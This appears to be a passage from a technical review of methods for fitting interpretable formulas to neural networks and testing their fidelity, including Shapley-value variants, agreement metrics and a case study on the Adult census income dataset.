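Their opposite case comes from cancer research. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response from the sum of their measurements plus noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. When several genes correlate, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, and the dropped genes may include the one that matters. Ranking the genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional value. The researcher in this case wants to learn about the biology rather than the model.

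Another solution was to replace the lasso with an elastic net, a variant that spreads weight over correlated features. The interventional ranking then found more of the right genes. Chen and colleagues conclude that being true to the model is the better choice for most uses of explainable AI. That includes explaining a network with a formula, unless the reader is mainly interested in the data.

### The case against altering features one at a time

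The interventional version also has a weakness. In *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn that the usual way of calculating Shapley values, which draws the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones, "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. Chen and colleagues attribute to Frye and colleagues the related objection that altering features separately tests the model on inputs that could never occur.

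For example, the mortgage data that Aas and colleagues use include the lowest and highest daily balances of the same bank account. Altering these features separately can produce a customer whose lowest balance is above the highest. No such customer appears in the training data, so the output of a model that predicts defaults may be arbitrary for one.

For these data, the choice of method can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on 12,696 customers, grouped the 28 features by correlation and explained individual predictions. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under the conditional method lowered it most under the usual method.

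They regard the conditional answer as more trustworthy because of their simulations. In one simulation with ten features, the average error was 1.18 for the usual method and 0.20 for their best alternative. But they measured error against the exact conditional values, which the usual method doesn't estimate. The simulations show that their estimates of conditional influence are good, but not that an explanation should report conditional influence.

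Conditional values also require a model of how all the features vary together, which is often harder to obtain than the formula. Aas and colleagues tried Gaussian distributions and weighted averages over similar records, among other approaches. *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas* (Aas, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) proposed more flexible distributions. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops a new estimator, but assumes that all features are continuous, which rules out categorical features such as occupation.

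The objection about impossible inputs also applies to shuffling, but not in the worked example, where every combination of x₁ and x₂ occurs in the dataset and shuffling only makes some of them more common. If x₂ always equalled |x₁|, half of the shuffled records would be combinations that never occur. The formula x₂ could then be used to predict the network's output for future records of the same kind without error, but not to find out what happens when x₂ changes.

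### Formulas that exposed a wrong law

Formulas fitted to a model's outputs don't always end up describing the dataset instead of the model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions on new orbits with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, and used PySR to search for a formula linking those predictions to the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r.

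Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three left out the distance. As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same kind of search on its predictions found Newton's law in every sample.

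Fitting a formula to the true forces would have produced Newton's law and hidden the transformer's failure. The control makes the negative result convincing because it shows that the search can find the law when a model follows it.

The five formulas are less reliable as descriptions of what the transformer does compute. The expression cos(cos(2.19m₁)) lies between 0.54 and 1, so it varies by less than a factor of two, while real forces between a sun and its planets vary far more. There may be no short formula for the transformer's predictions, in which case the search returned whatever fitted each sample slightly better than a constant. That would also explain why the search found five different laws for the same model.

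Tan and colleagues found something similar, on a smaller scale, with the small language model they tested on multiplication. As with multiplication, PySR found the correct equations for addition and for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit but recommended others. For counting the ones in a string of six binary digits, the correct equation, the sum of the digits, was not on the front. A search on the true counts should have found that sum easily, so the model's errors probably explain its absence.

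## Testing whether a formula describes the network

Analysts usually judge a fitted formula by its fidelity alone. The fidelity score depends on the chosen inputs, and it doesn't show whether the formula and the network respond to the same features.

### What a fidelity score leaves out

Eshbaugh calls the R² between a network and its best linear imitation the linearity score. He first checked it on artificial data from y = x·sin(x), with x between −4 and 4. The network learned this curve almost perfectly (R² of 0.98), but its linearity score was about zero. That score is correct because the curve is symmetric about x = 0, so the best straight line through it is flat.

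In the earlier insurance example, the surrogate closely matched the network's predictions but predicted the true costs less accurately than a linear model fitted directly to them (R² of 0.67 against 0.78). Some shortfall is unavoidable, since least squares on the costs finds the linear formula with the smallest squared error on those records.

The gap of 0.11 is oddly large, though. If all the scores came from the same records and exact least squares, adding a linear formula to the network would remove 0.11 of its total error of 0.13 and raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hard to believe for insurance costs. Part of the gap probably comes from how he fitted the surrogate or from differences between training and test records.

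The California house prices are a clearer example, because fidelity was about the same in the highest-income tenth as in the income range used for training. The surrogate's typical error was 0.20 larger than the network's in the training range, but 0.09 smaller in the top tenth because the network had become much less accurate there, which the fidelity score did not reflect.

These results measure accuracy, so they aren't evidence that the surrogate describes the network poorly. Fidelity has a more serious limitation for explanation, because a formula can have high fidelity while using features the network doesn't rely on. The following tests check for this.

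### Breaking the correlations

The analyst keeps the formula fixed, shuffles one feature's column at a time, queries the network on the resulting records and recomputes fidelity. In the earlier example with x₁ and x₂, this exposed a formula that used a feature the network ignored. Because only one column is shuffled each time, the test also shows which feature is responsible.

A large drop means the formula can't be used to predict what happens when features vary separately, but it doesn't establish why the formula fails. The formula may have relied on a stand-in feature, or the network may behave erratically on combinations that weren't in its training data. A compromise is to exchange values only between similar records, for example weekly hours between people in the same occupation. This avoids many absurd records but leaves the features partly correlated.

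The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that correlated inputs can bias both the construction of a surrogate and the influences analysts later calculate from it. A better influence measure therefore can't fix a formula that already contains the wrong feature.

### Changing one feature and comparing the responses

A more direct test is to change one feature in a record and compare the resulting changes in the network's logit and the formula's. The table shows the results for the four people in the first income example.

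| Change | Network | Formula fitted to the labels | Formula fitted to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 hours, with 12 years of education | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 40 to 60 hours, with 16 years of education | 2.50 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 12 to 16 years of education, at 40 hours | 0.95 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 12 to 16 years of education, at 60 hours | 3.35 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

Both formulas predict the same class as the network for all four people, but only the second responds to interventions as the network does. The test can rule out a formula that gives the wrong interventional influence, even if its overall fidelity is high.

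The comparison should measure how much the formula's responses differ from the network's, not just how well they correlate. If every response of a formula were half as large as the network's, the correlation would be perfect and every odds ratio would be wrong. It also helps to change some pairs of features together, because changing one feature at a time only tests inputs that differ from a real record in a single feature.

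### Records where the network contradicts the label

A formula that mostly fits the dataset rather than the network will tend to match the label when the network is wrong. Its overall agreement with the network can still be high, because most networks are usually right.

Suppose a two-class network is 85% accurate, a formula is 83% accurate, and they agree on 90% of records. They must then both be wrong on 11% of records. The formula reproduces 93% of the network's correct answers but only 73% of its errors.

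Agreement also needs a baseline. If the errors of these two classifiers were unrelated, they would still agree on 73% of records. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) corrects for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The paper applies kappa to whether two classifiers are right or wrong on the same inputs. With two classes, both are right or both are wrong exactly when they give the same answer, so kappa is class fidelity corrected for chance. In the example it is 0.63.

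*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that kappa can't be high when the two classifiers' accuracies differ substantially, and that it is undefined when neither makes any errors. If the network's accuracy were 85% and the formula's were 75%, they would have to disagree on at least 10% of records, and kappa could be at most 0.69.

Sharing some of the network's errors is also weak evidence that a formula describes the network. If a person earns more than $50,000 for a reason that no feature records, almost any sensible model will get the label wrong.

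### A second formula fitted to the labels alone

To find more informative records, the analyst can fit a second formula, of the same form as the surrogate, to the labels and look at the cases where its predictions differ from the network's. A surrogate that describes this particular network should match the network's predictions in those cases.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) compared whole formulas this way in *Distill-and-Compare*. They fitted one additive formula to a model's risk scores and another to the recorded outcomes for the same records, then subtracted one formula's curves from the other's. They studied existing scoring systems, not neural networks they had trained, but the same comparison works for neural networks.

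The Chicago Police data provided a good check. The data contain 16 features, and the police say that their score for involvement in shootings uses eight of them. The formula fitted to the scores gave the other eight no importance. Those eight did carry information about the outcomes, since the formula fitted to the outcomes gave them some importance.

For COMPAS, the commercial score for reoffending, the two formulas agreed on the effect of prior offences but gave gender opposite effects. This result is less secure because every surrogate was typically off by at least about 2 points on COMPAS's ten-point scale.

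Tan and colleagues suspected that the dataset lacked features that COMPAS uses. They tested this by checking whether both formulas made larger errors on the same people, as they should if a missing feature influences the score and also predicts reoffending. The correlation between the two sets of errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three systems. Adding 3,000 more people barely improved the imitation of COMPAS, which also suggests that the missing information mattered more than the number of records.

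If the two formulas clearly differ, the surrogate is not merely repeating what the labels would have given. Tan and colleagues also take similarity between the formulas as a sign that the surrogate is faithful, which seems too generous. Similar formulas may mean that the network learned the pattern in the labels, but they also arise when a surrogate of restricted shape picks up the same correlations from the network's outputs and from the labels.

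### Refitting on retrained networks

Training starts from random weights, so training again on the same data gives a different network. If an analyst fits a formula to each network and gets the same one both times, either the networks agree on what the formula describes or the formula misses a difference between them.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured how much such networks differ in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained pools of 100 networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on each of three tabular datasets. For pairs of similarly accurate networks that predicted the same class for an input, they compared the features that mattered most to each prediction. Changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap between these features more than changing the order of the training records. It also produced the most disagreement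 between predictions.

These comparisons depend on attribution methods, which have their own errors, so Apicella and colleagues don't treat low overlap as proof that two networks work differently inside.

A formula may also change because the search for it is random, so repeated searches on a single network should come first. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the two sources of change for SHAP, a widely used program for estimating Shapley values. It first retrains the model with the explainer's random seed fixed, then reruns the explainer on a fixed model. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on two small datasets, but the explainer's own randomness had the larger effect on two larger ones.

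The analyst can then score every formula on every network. A formula fitted to the third network should imitate the third network better than it imitates the seventh. If it imitates both equally well, it may still be accurate, but it describes what the networks have in common, which may be little more than the main pattern in the dataset.

### Networks with a planted rule

All these tests compare a formula with a network whose rule nobody knows, but researchers can also test the method itself on a case with a known answer. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified real datasets so that they knew which features ought to matter.

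Planting a rule in the data doesn't guarantee that the network learns it, as Wetzel's experiment with two equally predictive products showed. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed image labels to depend on objects in the centre and at the edge, but their trained network was 100% accurate using only the objects at the edge. An explanation that correctly left out the centre would have failed a test that compared it with the designed rule.

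They therefore set the weights by hand. One of their networks has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, and counts the pixels of certain colours. A much smaller network would be enough to test a formula method. An analyst could hand-set the weights of a ReLU network so that it uses only weekly hours, run real records through it, and check whether the fitted formula includes education.

If the method fails on such a network, it can't be trusted with rules of that kind. Success is weaker evidence, because trained networks are less tidy. Tan and colleagues recovered the coefficients 3, 1 and 1 of a known police scoring rule and gave every other feature zero, but the rule was itself additive, so this was close to the easiest possible test for an additive formula.

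Zhang and colleagues also built in erratic responses to colours outside the design, to imitate a trained network on unfamiliar inputs. This made the usual check of altering an input and watching the output unreliable. Shuffling records can cause the same problem.

### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis showed apparent responses in some brain regions because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks have a similar problem, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate.

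On this view, an explanation is a surrogate chosen from a set of permitted candidates to answer stated questions about the network. A formula can fail as an explanation in four ways. The estimate may be unstable, so that a different sample of inputs gives a different formula. Every permitted formula may fit the network badly, or several incompatible formulas may fit it equally well. Finally, the analyst may claim something other than what was measured, for instance by reporting a conditional influence as an interventional one.

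The paper collects evidence that many methods for interpreting networks give plausible results even when the network's weights are random. These methods include maps of the important pixels in an image, and probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a network's internal values. In one of the paper's own experiments, the researchers trained probes to detect whether film reviews were positive from the internal values of the language model BERT. The probes did better than guessing at every layer. But when the researchers repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, the results for the trained model were not statistically distinguishable from those for the copies at any layer.

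The proposed remedy is to run the whole procedure on B comparison networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of comparison networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 comparison networks, a trained network that beats them all gets a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. If three of them match or beat it, the p-value is 4/21, or 0.19. The comparison networks can have entirely random weights, random weights in some layers only, or weights from partway through training. Researchers can also shuffle the labels. Each choice tests a different claim, so researchers have to report which one they used.

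An untrained network also computes a definite function, so a formula that closely imitates it correctly describes that function and is not a false discovery. Comparing trained and untrained networks can still show that a formula's high fidelity is not evidence of something the network learned.

A formula may fit a trained network closely because of the network's design rather than its training. Teney and Hartmann (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that even simple untrained networks strongly favour functions of a certain complexity, and that components such as ReLUs push them towards simple ones. If short formulas reach an R² of 0.95 on untrained networks of the same design, a score of 0.95 on the trained network is little evidence about the effect of training. The trained network may even score lower because it has learned something complicated. For a claim about one feature, it is better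 to compare that feature's influence in the formulas for the trained and untrained networks than to compare the formulas' fidelity.

### Two formulas that no query separates

An explanation is identifiable if the questions put to the network leave only one candidate standing. Suppose a dataset contains age (A), years of schooling (S) and years of work experience (X), and that whoever compiled it calculated experience as X = A − S − 6. Consider two formulas for the logit:

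z = −2 + 0.1X

z = −2 + 0.1(A − S − 6)

| Age | Schooling | Experience | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 22 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 12 | 32 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 12 | 22 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The two formulas agree on every possible record of this dataset, so they will have the same fidelity, errors and kappa no matter how much more data is collected. But the first implies that the network ignores age, and the second implies that it ignores experience. Any weighted average of the two fits just as well.

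The last row breaks the rule that links the features, and querying the network on one such input is enough to tell the formulas apart. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that adding queries can shrink but never enlarge the set of explanations that answer every query correctly.

Preferring the simplest formula gives a unique answer here because the first is shorter, but that choice is made without examining the network. The paper also describes a case in which this preference doesn't give a unique answer. Two internal units both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Each unit alone explains the network's behaviour as well and as simply as the other. Only setting one unit by hand reveals that both are connected to the output.

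An analyst who doesn't query the network with impossible records can justifiably report only that the network uses experience, or age and schooling, or a mixture of these. That is enough to predict the network's output for real people.

### Predictions, attributions and mechanisms in language models

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether two models give the same answers and whether they respond to the same parts of the input. They wanted to know when researchers can study an open language model in place of one whose internals they can't see. They compared eleven models in pairs on 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a text passage.

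Prediction agreement is the squared correlation (r²) between the two models' logits. Attribution agreement is the correlation between the changes in their logits when one sentence or word is deleted at a time. Some internal quantities were also compared in the five open models.

| Comparison | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.718 |
| Attributions, deleting sentences | 0.451 |
| Attributions, deleting words | 0.168 |
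| Attention (how strongly a model draws on each part of the text) | 0.904 |
| Size of the internal change after a deletion | 0.843 |
| How far that change points towards "yes" or "no" | 0.201 |

Models that agreed on the answer often disagreed about which sentences supported it. Internal similarity could also be misleading, because attention was nearly the same across models, but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions (median r² of 0.002).

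Much of the gap between predictions and attributions came from pooling questions whose correct answer was "yes" with those whose correct answer was "no". For the "yes" questions, the median was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. For the "no" questions, the medians were 0.407 and 0.429. When both models were right, attributions agreed more than predictions did.

The effect of pooling carries over to small classifiers. If two classifiers have logits of 3 or −3 depending on the label, plus independent noise with a variance of 1, their logits have an r² of 0.81 when pooled over both classes but zero within either class. A formula's fidelity within each class is therefore worth reporting alongside the overall figure.

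Chlenski and colleagues' numbers don't apply to formulas, because their study compared models that different companies had trained, none of which was fitted to imitate another as a formula is fitted to imitate a network. Deleting a sentence also has no exact counterpart in a table, where the analyst has to replace the feature's value with another. Internal quantities usually can't be compared either, since most of the formulas discussed here have no hidden layers.

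### The function and the internal steps

A formula could pass all of these tests and still not describe how the network computes its output. The xNN, for example, built the product of two features from two squares. Another network might do the same without ever multiplying the features, and testing its inputs and outputs could not reveal this.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Same behavior, different mechanism* that two small networks, one with feedback between its units and one without, respond identically to every input at a chosen delay. No number of input-output trials at that delay can distinguish them, but recording a single internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. The researchers also trained 30 networks on one task. All were 100% accurate, but the smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen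 and four in one.

Access to a network's internals doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched a network with two hidden layers of three units that computes an exclusive-or. They found 85 parts of the network that could each compute the function alone, with about 536 consistent interpretations per part on average. They discuss the reply that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation serves its purpose, such as predicting or controlling the network.

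Many uses of a formula require only that it match the network's outputs. A loan applicant wants to know which changes would alter the decision, and an auditor may want to know whether the output responds to marital status. A formula can answer both questions without reproducing the order of the network's calculations, provided that the tests covered the relevant inputs.

A formula for the function a network computes isn't enough to repair the network by editing its weights, or to predict how further training will change it. Two networks with the same formula may need different edits. The formula is also a poor basis for ruling out unusual behaviour on untested inputs, because a hidden unit that stays off on all the test records has no effect on the network's outputs for those records.

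## Census income data as a test case

Many researchers test explanation methods on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The columns contain overlapping information, so it is hard to determine how much each one influences a prediction. Most people in the dataset earn less than $50,000, which makes high fidelity easy to reach.

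### The records and their source

According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) page, Barry Becker extracted the 48,842 records from the "1994 Census database". He kept people over 16 who reported some weekly working hours, an adjusted gross income above $100 and a sampling weight above 1. Because the records cover only people with jobs, a formula's fidelity to a network on this data may not hold for anyone else.

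Kohavi and Becker (1996) ask users of the dataset to cite Kohavi's paper on combining decision trees with naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. That paper is about accuracy. Other people later used the dataset in research on fairness and explanation.

The phrase "1994 Census database" doesn't identify a particular survey, but in *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the records to a yearly supplement of the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 US households a month. They matched 13 of the 15 columns (14 features and the label) exactly, and their reconstruction has 49,531 records. The label seems to be based on adjusted gross income, since the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000) page warns that a related dataset uses total personal income instead and may behave differently.

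In 1994, $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of individual income, so only about 24% of the records have the label "yes".

The dataset is probably popular largely because it is convenient. It is free, fairly large and already divided into training and test records, and it includes age, sex and race, which fairness researchers need. Ding and colleagues date its first use in fairness research to 2009 and count more than 300 papers in the field that had used it by 2021. Two widely used fairness packages, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, include it as a standard example. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes it as one of three datasets that serve as the field's de facto benchmark.

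### Columns that overlap

Six of the 14 features are numeric: age, weekly hours, capital gains, capital losses, an education code and the sampling weight. The other eight are categorical: type of employer, education level, marital status, occupation, relationship, race, sex and native country. Three groups of columns make it hard to judge the features' influence from a formula.

Education appears in two columns. One names the level, from preschool to doctorate, and the other numbers the same 16 levels in order. A high-school diploma is code 9 and a bachelor's degree is code 13, so the codes are not years of schooling. Suppose a network's logit is 1.2 higher for a bachelor's degree than for a high-school diploma. Among people with these two levels, the following formulas are equally good.

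| Input | 0.3 · code | 2.7 + 1.2 · bachelor's |
|---|---|---|
| High school, code 9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Bachelor's, code 13 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Bachelor's, code 9 (impossible) | 2.7 | 3.9 |

No real record can show which education column the network uses, so it makes sense to report one influence for education as a whole or to drop one of the columns before training.

The relationship column overlaps with marital status and sex because its values include "husband" and "wife". The term 0.5 · husband, for example, is almost the same function as 0.5 · married · male. Analysts could therefore describe the same behaviour as either a main effect of relationship or an interaction between marital status and sex.

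The third problem is the sampling weight, called fnlwgt, which reflects how many people in the population a record represents. According to Hugging Face's *Adult Census Income Dataset* page, the Census Bureau adjusts these weights to match independent population estimates. SCI2S's *Adult data set* page gives their range as 12,285 to 1,490,400. They can't be plain head counts, because even the lowest value multiplied by the number of records gives about 600 million people, more than twice the US population at the time.

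The weight isn't a characteristic of the person, so its influence would be hard to interpret. A network can still use it as a weak signal of which group someone belongs to, or to memorise individual records. The column is better used to weight each record when calculating averages, such as the average effect of education across American workers rather than just the people in the file.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, trained a 12-layer network on all the census features, including both education columns and the sampling weight. For each person, they searched for the closest flip point, which is the nearest input that lies exactly on the network's boundary between the classes. The search allowed only one category per feature but did not require the features to be consistent with one another.

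The results reflect the overlaps between features. For 2.5% of the people in the low-income category, the closest flip point changed "husband" to "wife", and in a third of those cases it also changed the sex to male. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary infer that the network treats being a wife and being male as both helpful for a high income. This may describe the network correctly, but no consistent record combines the two. A master's degree had one of the strongest positive effects, while a professional degree had none, possibly because the network had learned the effect of a professional degree through the education code instead.

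### Agreement with no features at all

The simplest surrogate is a constant that predicts a low income for everyone. Its accuracy on the Adult data is about 76%. Its fidelity is the share of records that the network puts in the low-income class.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary don't report what share of records their network classifies as low-income, but its test accuracy of 86.1% means the share must be between 62% and 90%. The exact figure depends on how the 13.9% of errors divide between high earners classified as low-income and low earners classified as high-income. If the two kinds of error are equally common, the share is 76%, and if the first is twice as common as the second, it is 81%. A formula that uses no features and always predicts low income could thus match the network on about four records in five.

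A formula fitted to the labels, without querying the network, does even better. Ding and colleagues report 85% accuracy for a standard logistic regression, so it is wrong on 15% of records, while the network is wrong on about 14%. Even if the two models were never wrong on the same record, they would disagree on only about 29% of records, so they must agree on at least about 71%. They probably agree on far more, because they are likely to share many errors.

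High fidelity is even easier to achieve for some groups. In 1994, $50,000 was at the 89th percentile of women's income, so always predicting an income below $50,000 is right for about 89% of women. The logistic regression reached 92.7% for women, less than four points higher.

Suppose a network puts 19% of records in the high-income class, and a formula agrees with it on 90% of all records. The 10% on which they disagree could include more than half of the people the network considers high earners. Reporting fidelity separately for the two predicted classes, or comparing logits, is therefore more informative. Cohen's kappa also helps if the analyst calculates chance agreement from how often each model predicts each class, because a formula that always predicts the same class then scores zero.

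### A perfect score for a constant

Luo and colleagues tested SRNet, which searches for one expression per layer, on the Adult data. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, then compared SRNet with the local methods LIME and MAPLE on artificial points meant to lie near the network's decision boundary.

| Method | Agreement on fitting points | Agreement on test points |
|---|---|---|
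| LIME | 84.5% | 71.3% |
| MAPLE | 98.5% | 92.1% |
| SRNet | 100% | 100% |

SRNet scored 100% in all 30 runs. Its published formula gives each class a score, and the softmax turns the two scores into probabilities. If s is the race code plus capital gain minus the relationship code, the score for the high-income class is

−14.16 − (0.42 − 0.00043s) / (0.489 + 0.0025s)

The score for the high-income class is about −15.0 when s is zero and never rises above −13.9, however large the capital gain. The score for the low-income class stays near +15. The formula therefore gives every person less than one chance in a trillion of earning over $50,000.

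SRNet found a constant, which can match the network on every point only if the network predicts the same class at all of them. The sample that was meant to surround the decision boundary therefore never crossed it. Luo and colleagues conclude that the classification depends only on relationship, race and capital gain, but the class their formula predicts doesn't depend on any feature.

SRNet's sampling may be responsible. It makes a capital gain of $90,000 as likely as one of $900, and it always returns the 1,000 points closest to the boundary, even if none of them is close. The network's output may also have been nearly constant. If nobody rescaled the inputs, the census's sampling weights, which are in the hundreds of thousands, could have dominated the other inputs.

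The comparison with the other methods means little in either case. If all three methods were tested on the same points, LIME and MAPLE did worse than a formula that gives the same output for every input.

The published names of the three features may be wrong. The formula uses columns 6, 7 and 9. In the repository's order, these are occupation, relationship and sex if counting starts at zero, or marital status, occupation and race if it starts at one. The published names match neither list, so they are correct only if the researchers removed or reordered columns, which they don't mention doing.

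Checking the network's predicted classes would have exposed all this immediately. If one class is missing from the fitting points, a fidelity score on those points can't show whether the formula captures what separates the classes.

### Local formulas for five people

Tan and colleagues used the Adult data to compare SLIME, which searches for a local formula, with LIME. Their network had 108 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units. All 14 original features produce 108 inputs when the categories are one-hot encoded and each of the three columns with missing values gets an extra category, so the inputs probably included the education code and the sampling weight.

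The researchers explained the network's output for five records and reported four measures, three of which are in the table. KL divergence measures how much the formula's class probabilities differ from the network's at the record itself, and is zero when they are identical. Cross-entropy compares the two sets of probabilities over 500 new artificial inputs around the record, with more weight on closer inputs. Class agreement is the weighted share of those inputs for which the formula and the network predict the same class.

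| Record | KL divergence: LIME, SLIME | Cross-entropy nearby: LIME, SLIME | Class agreement nearby: LIME, SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4116 | 0.73, 0.23 | 0.61, 0.61 | 100%, 100% |
| 11317 | 0.95, 0.00 | 1.17, 1.69 | 5%, 95% |
| 11038 | 0.31, 0.00 | 0.48, 0.10 | 100%, 100% |
| 184 | 0.00, 0.68 | 0.00, 0.27 | 100%, 100% |
| 30797 | 0.38, 0.04 | 1.17, 15.94 | 32%, 32% |

At the record, SLIME is closer to the network than LIME in four of the five cases. Its advantage is much less clear around the record. Its cross-entropy is lower than LIME's in one case, equal in one and higher in three. The fourth measure, the weighted squared error of the nearby probabilities, is lower for SLIME in three cases and for LIME in two. Class agreement differs only for record 11317, where the difference is very large.

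SLIME matches the network at record 30797 itself but not at nearby points, as also happened with one of the German credit records. Its cross-entropy there is almost 16, so it often assigns almost no probability to the class the network predicts.

Gaussian noise on one-hot columns can also produce unrealistic inputs in the neighbourhoods, such as a person who is 0.8 married and 0.3 divorced. With 108 input features, the distance weights can fall so steeply that a few of the 500 test inputs determine the whole score. Five records would be a small sample even without these problems.

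The formulas themselves use between seven and ten inputs each. For record 184, the probability of the first class is

1 / (x₂(x₆ + x₂₅ + x₂₇ + 0.03x₃₃ + x₉₇) + x₁₁ + 0.99)

If x₁₁ and all the inputs inside the inner bracket are zero, this gives 1.01, which isn't a possible probability.

Tan and colleagues don't name the inputs. If the inputs are in the usual order, with numeric features first and then each remaining feature's categories alphabetically, x₂ is the education code, x₂₅ is a doctorate and x₂₇ is a master's degree. The formula would then multiply two encodings of a person's education. On the same assumption, the two most common inputs, each in four of the five formulas, are a bachelor's degree and marriage to a civilian spouse. Both are plausible predictors of income, so their appearance in the formulas is weak evidence about this particular network.

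### Two kinds of Shapley values that barely differ

Census features correlate strongly, so interventional and conditional Shapley values should differ on them. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, compared the two on newer census data from Ding and colleagues and found almost no difference, but they did not compare the influence of each feature.

Researchers used census income data to test whether a model treats racial groups alike. They trained a linear model to predict income and calculated each person's Shapley values. They then trained a second model, the inspector, to predict a person's racial group from those values. If the inspector does better than chance, the features contribute differently to the income predictions for different groups. For one pair of groups, the inspector's AUC was 0.736438 with interventional Shapley values and 0.736439 with conditional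 ones.

Equal AUCs are expected here. For a linear model, interventional values are rescaled features, and under the usual Gaussian assumption, conditional values are weighted sums of the same features. A linear inspector can generally undo either transformation by adjusting its weights, so it reaches the same AUC even if the two methods attribute predictions to quite different features.

The inspector's coefficients were also almost identical, for instance 0.348170 and 0.348190 for marital status. This is harder to explain, because they should change when the inspector has to compensate for different inputs. The coefficient for hours has opposite signs in the two columns, but this is probably a misprint, since the difference printed next to it is tiny. The two sets of Shapley values were therefore probably almost the same. That would make sense if the features were nearly independent, but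 marital status, age and relationship are not. Perhaps the software's estimate of the correlations had little effect.

The experiment supports only the conclusion that the choice made no difference to this fairness test with linear models. It is not evidence that the choice doesn't matter for explaining income predictions. Comparing the two values feature by feature, for a network and for individual people, would test that much better.

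### The case for retiring Adult

Ding and colleagues criticise the dataset's age, thin documentation and outdated categories, but their main objection is to the $50,000 threshold, which was nearly twice the 1994 median income of $26,000. Their reconstruction contains actual incomes, so they could vary the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000, and they found that conclusions about fairness changed with it. For example, making a classifier satisfy common fairness criteria reduced its accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000.

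They didn't study explanations, but their objection applies here too. A network trained to pick out the top quarter of earners may rely on different features from one trained to separate the upper half from the lower half. With a threshold at the median, a constant formula would be right only half the time, so it would be harder for a trivial formula to reach high fidelity.

Their replacement is a set of five tasks from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. The income task keeps the $50,000 threshold, but by 2018 that was much closer to the middle of the income distribution. The table shows the accuracies they report for the 2018 data. The last column is the lowest possible agreement between the logistic regression and the boosted trees, calculated as before from the two models' accuracies.

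| Task | Records | Constant | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Lowest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% | 57% |
| Public health insurance | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% | 54% |
| Same address a year ago | 620,937 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% | 49% |
| Employed | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 53% |
| Commute over 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% | 22% |

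The new income task is a better test of fidelity than Adult, where the corresponding minimum is 71% and a constant prediction is correct for 76% of records. The address task may be a worse test than its last column suggests. Even the boosted trees beat the constant by only two points on that task, so they may well predict "same address" for nearly everyone, in which case a constant would closely match their predictions.

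Commuting time looks like the most useful task for comparing formulas of different shapes. A linear model barely improves on a constant prediction, while boosted trees improve on it by almost nine points. That improvement requires curves or interactions, and a network that had learned them would be hard to imitate with a linear formula.

The new income data have ten features, which include education only once and no sampling weight. Marital status, relationship and sex are still included, so their overlap remains. The data cover five years and 51 regions (the fifty states and Puerto Rico). Ding and colleagues found that a model trained in one state could do better or worse in another, with no reliable pattern. An analyst could test a formula the same way by fitting it to a network's outputs for one state and measuring its fidelity in the others.

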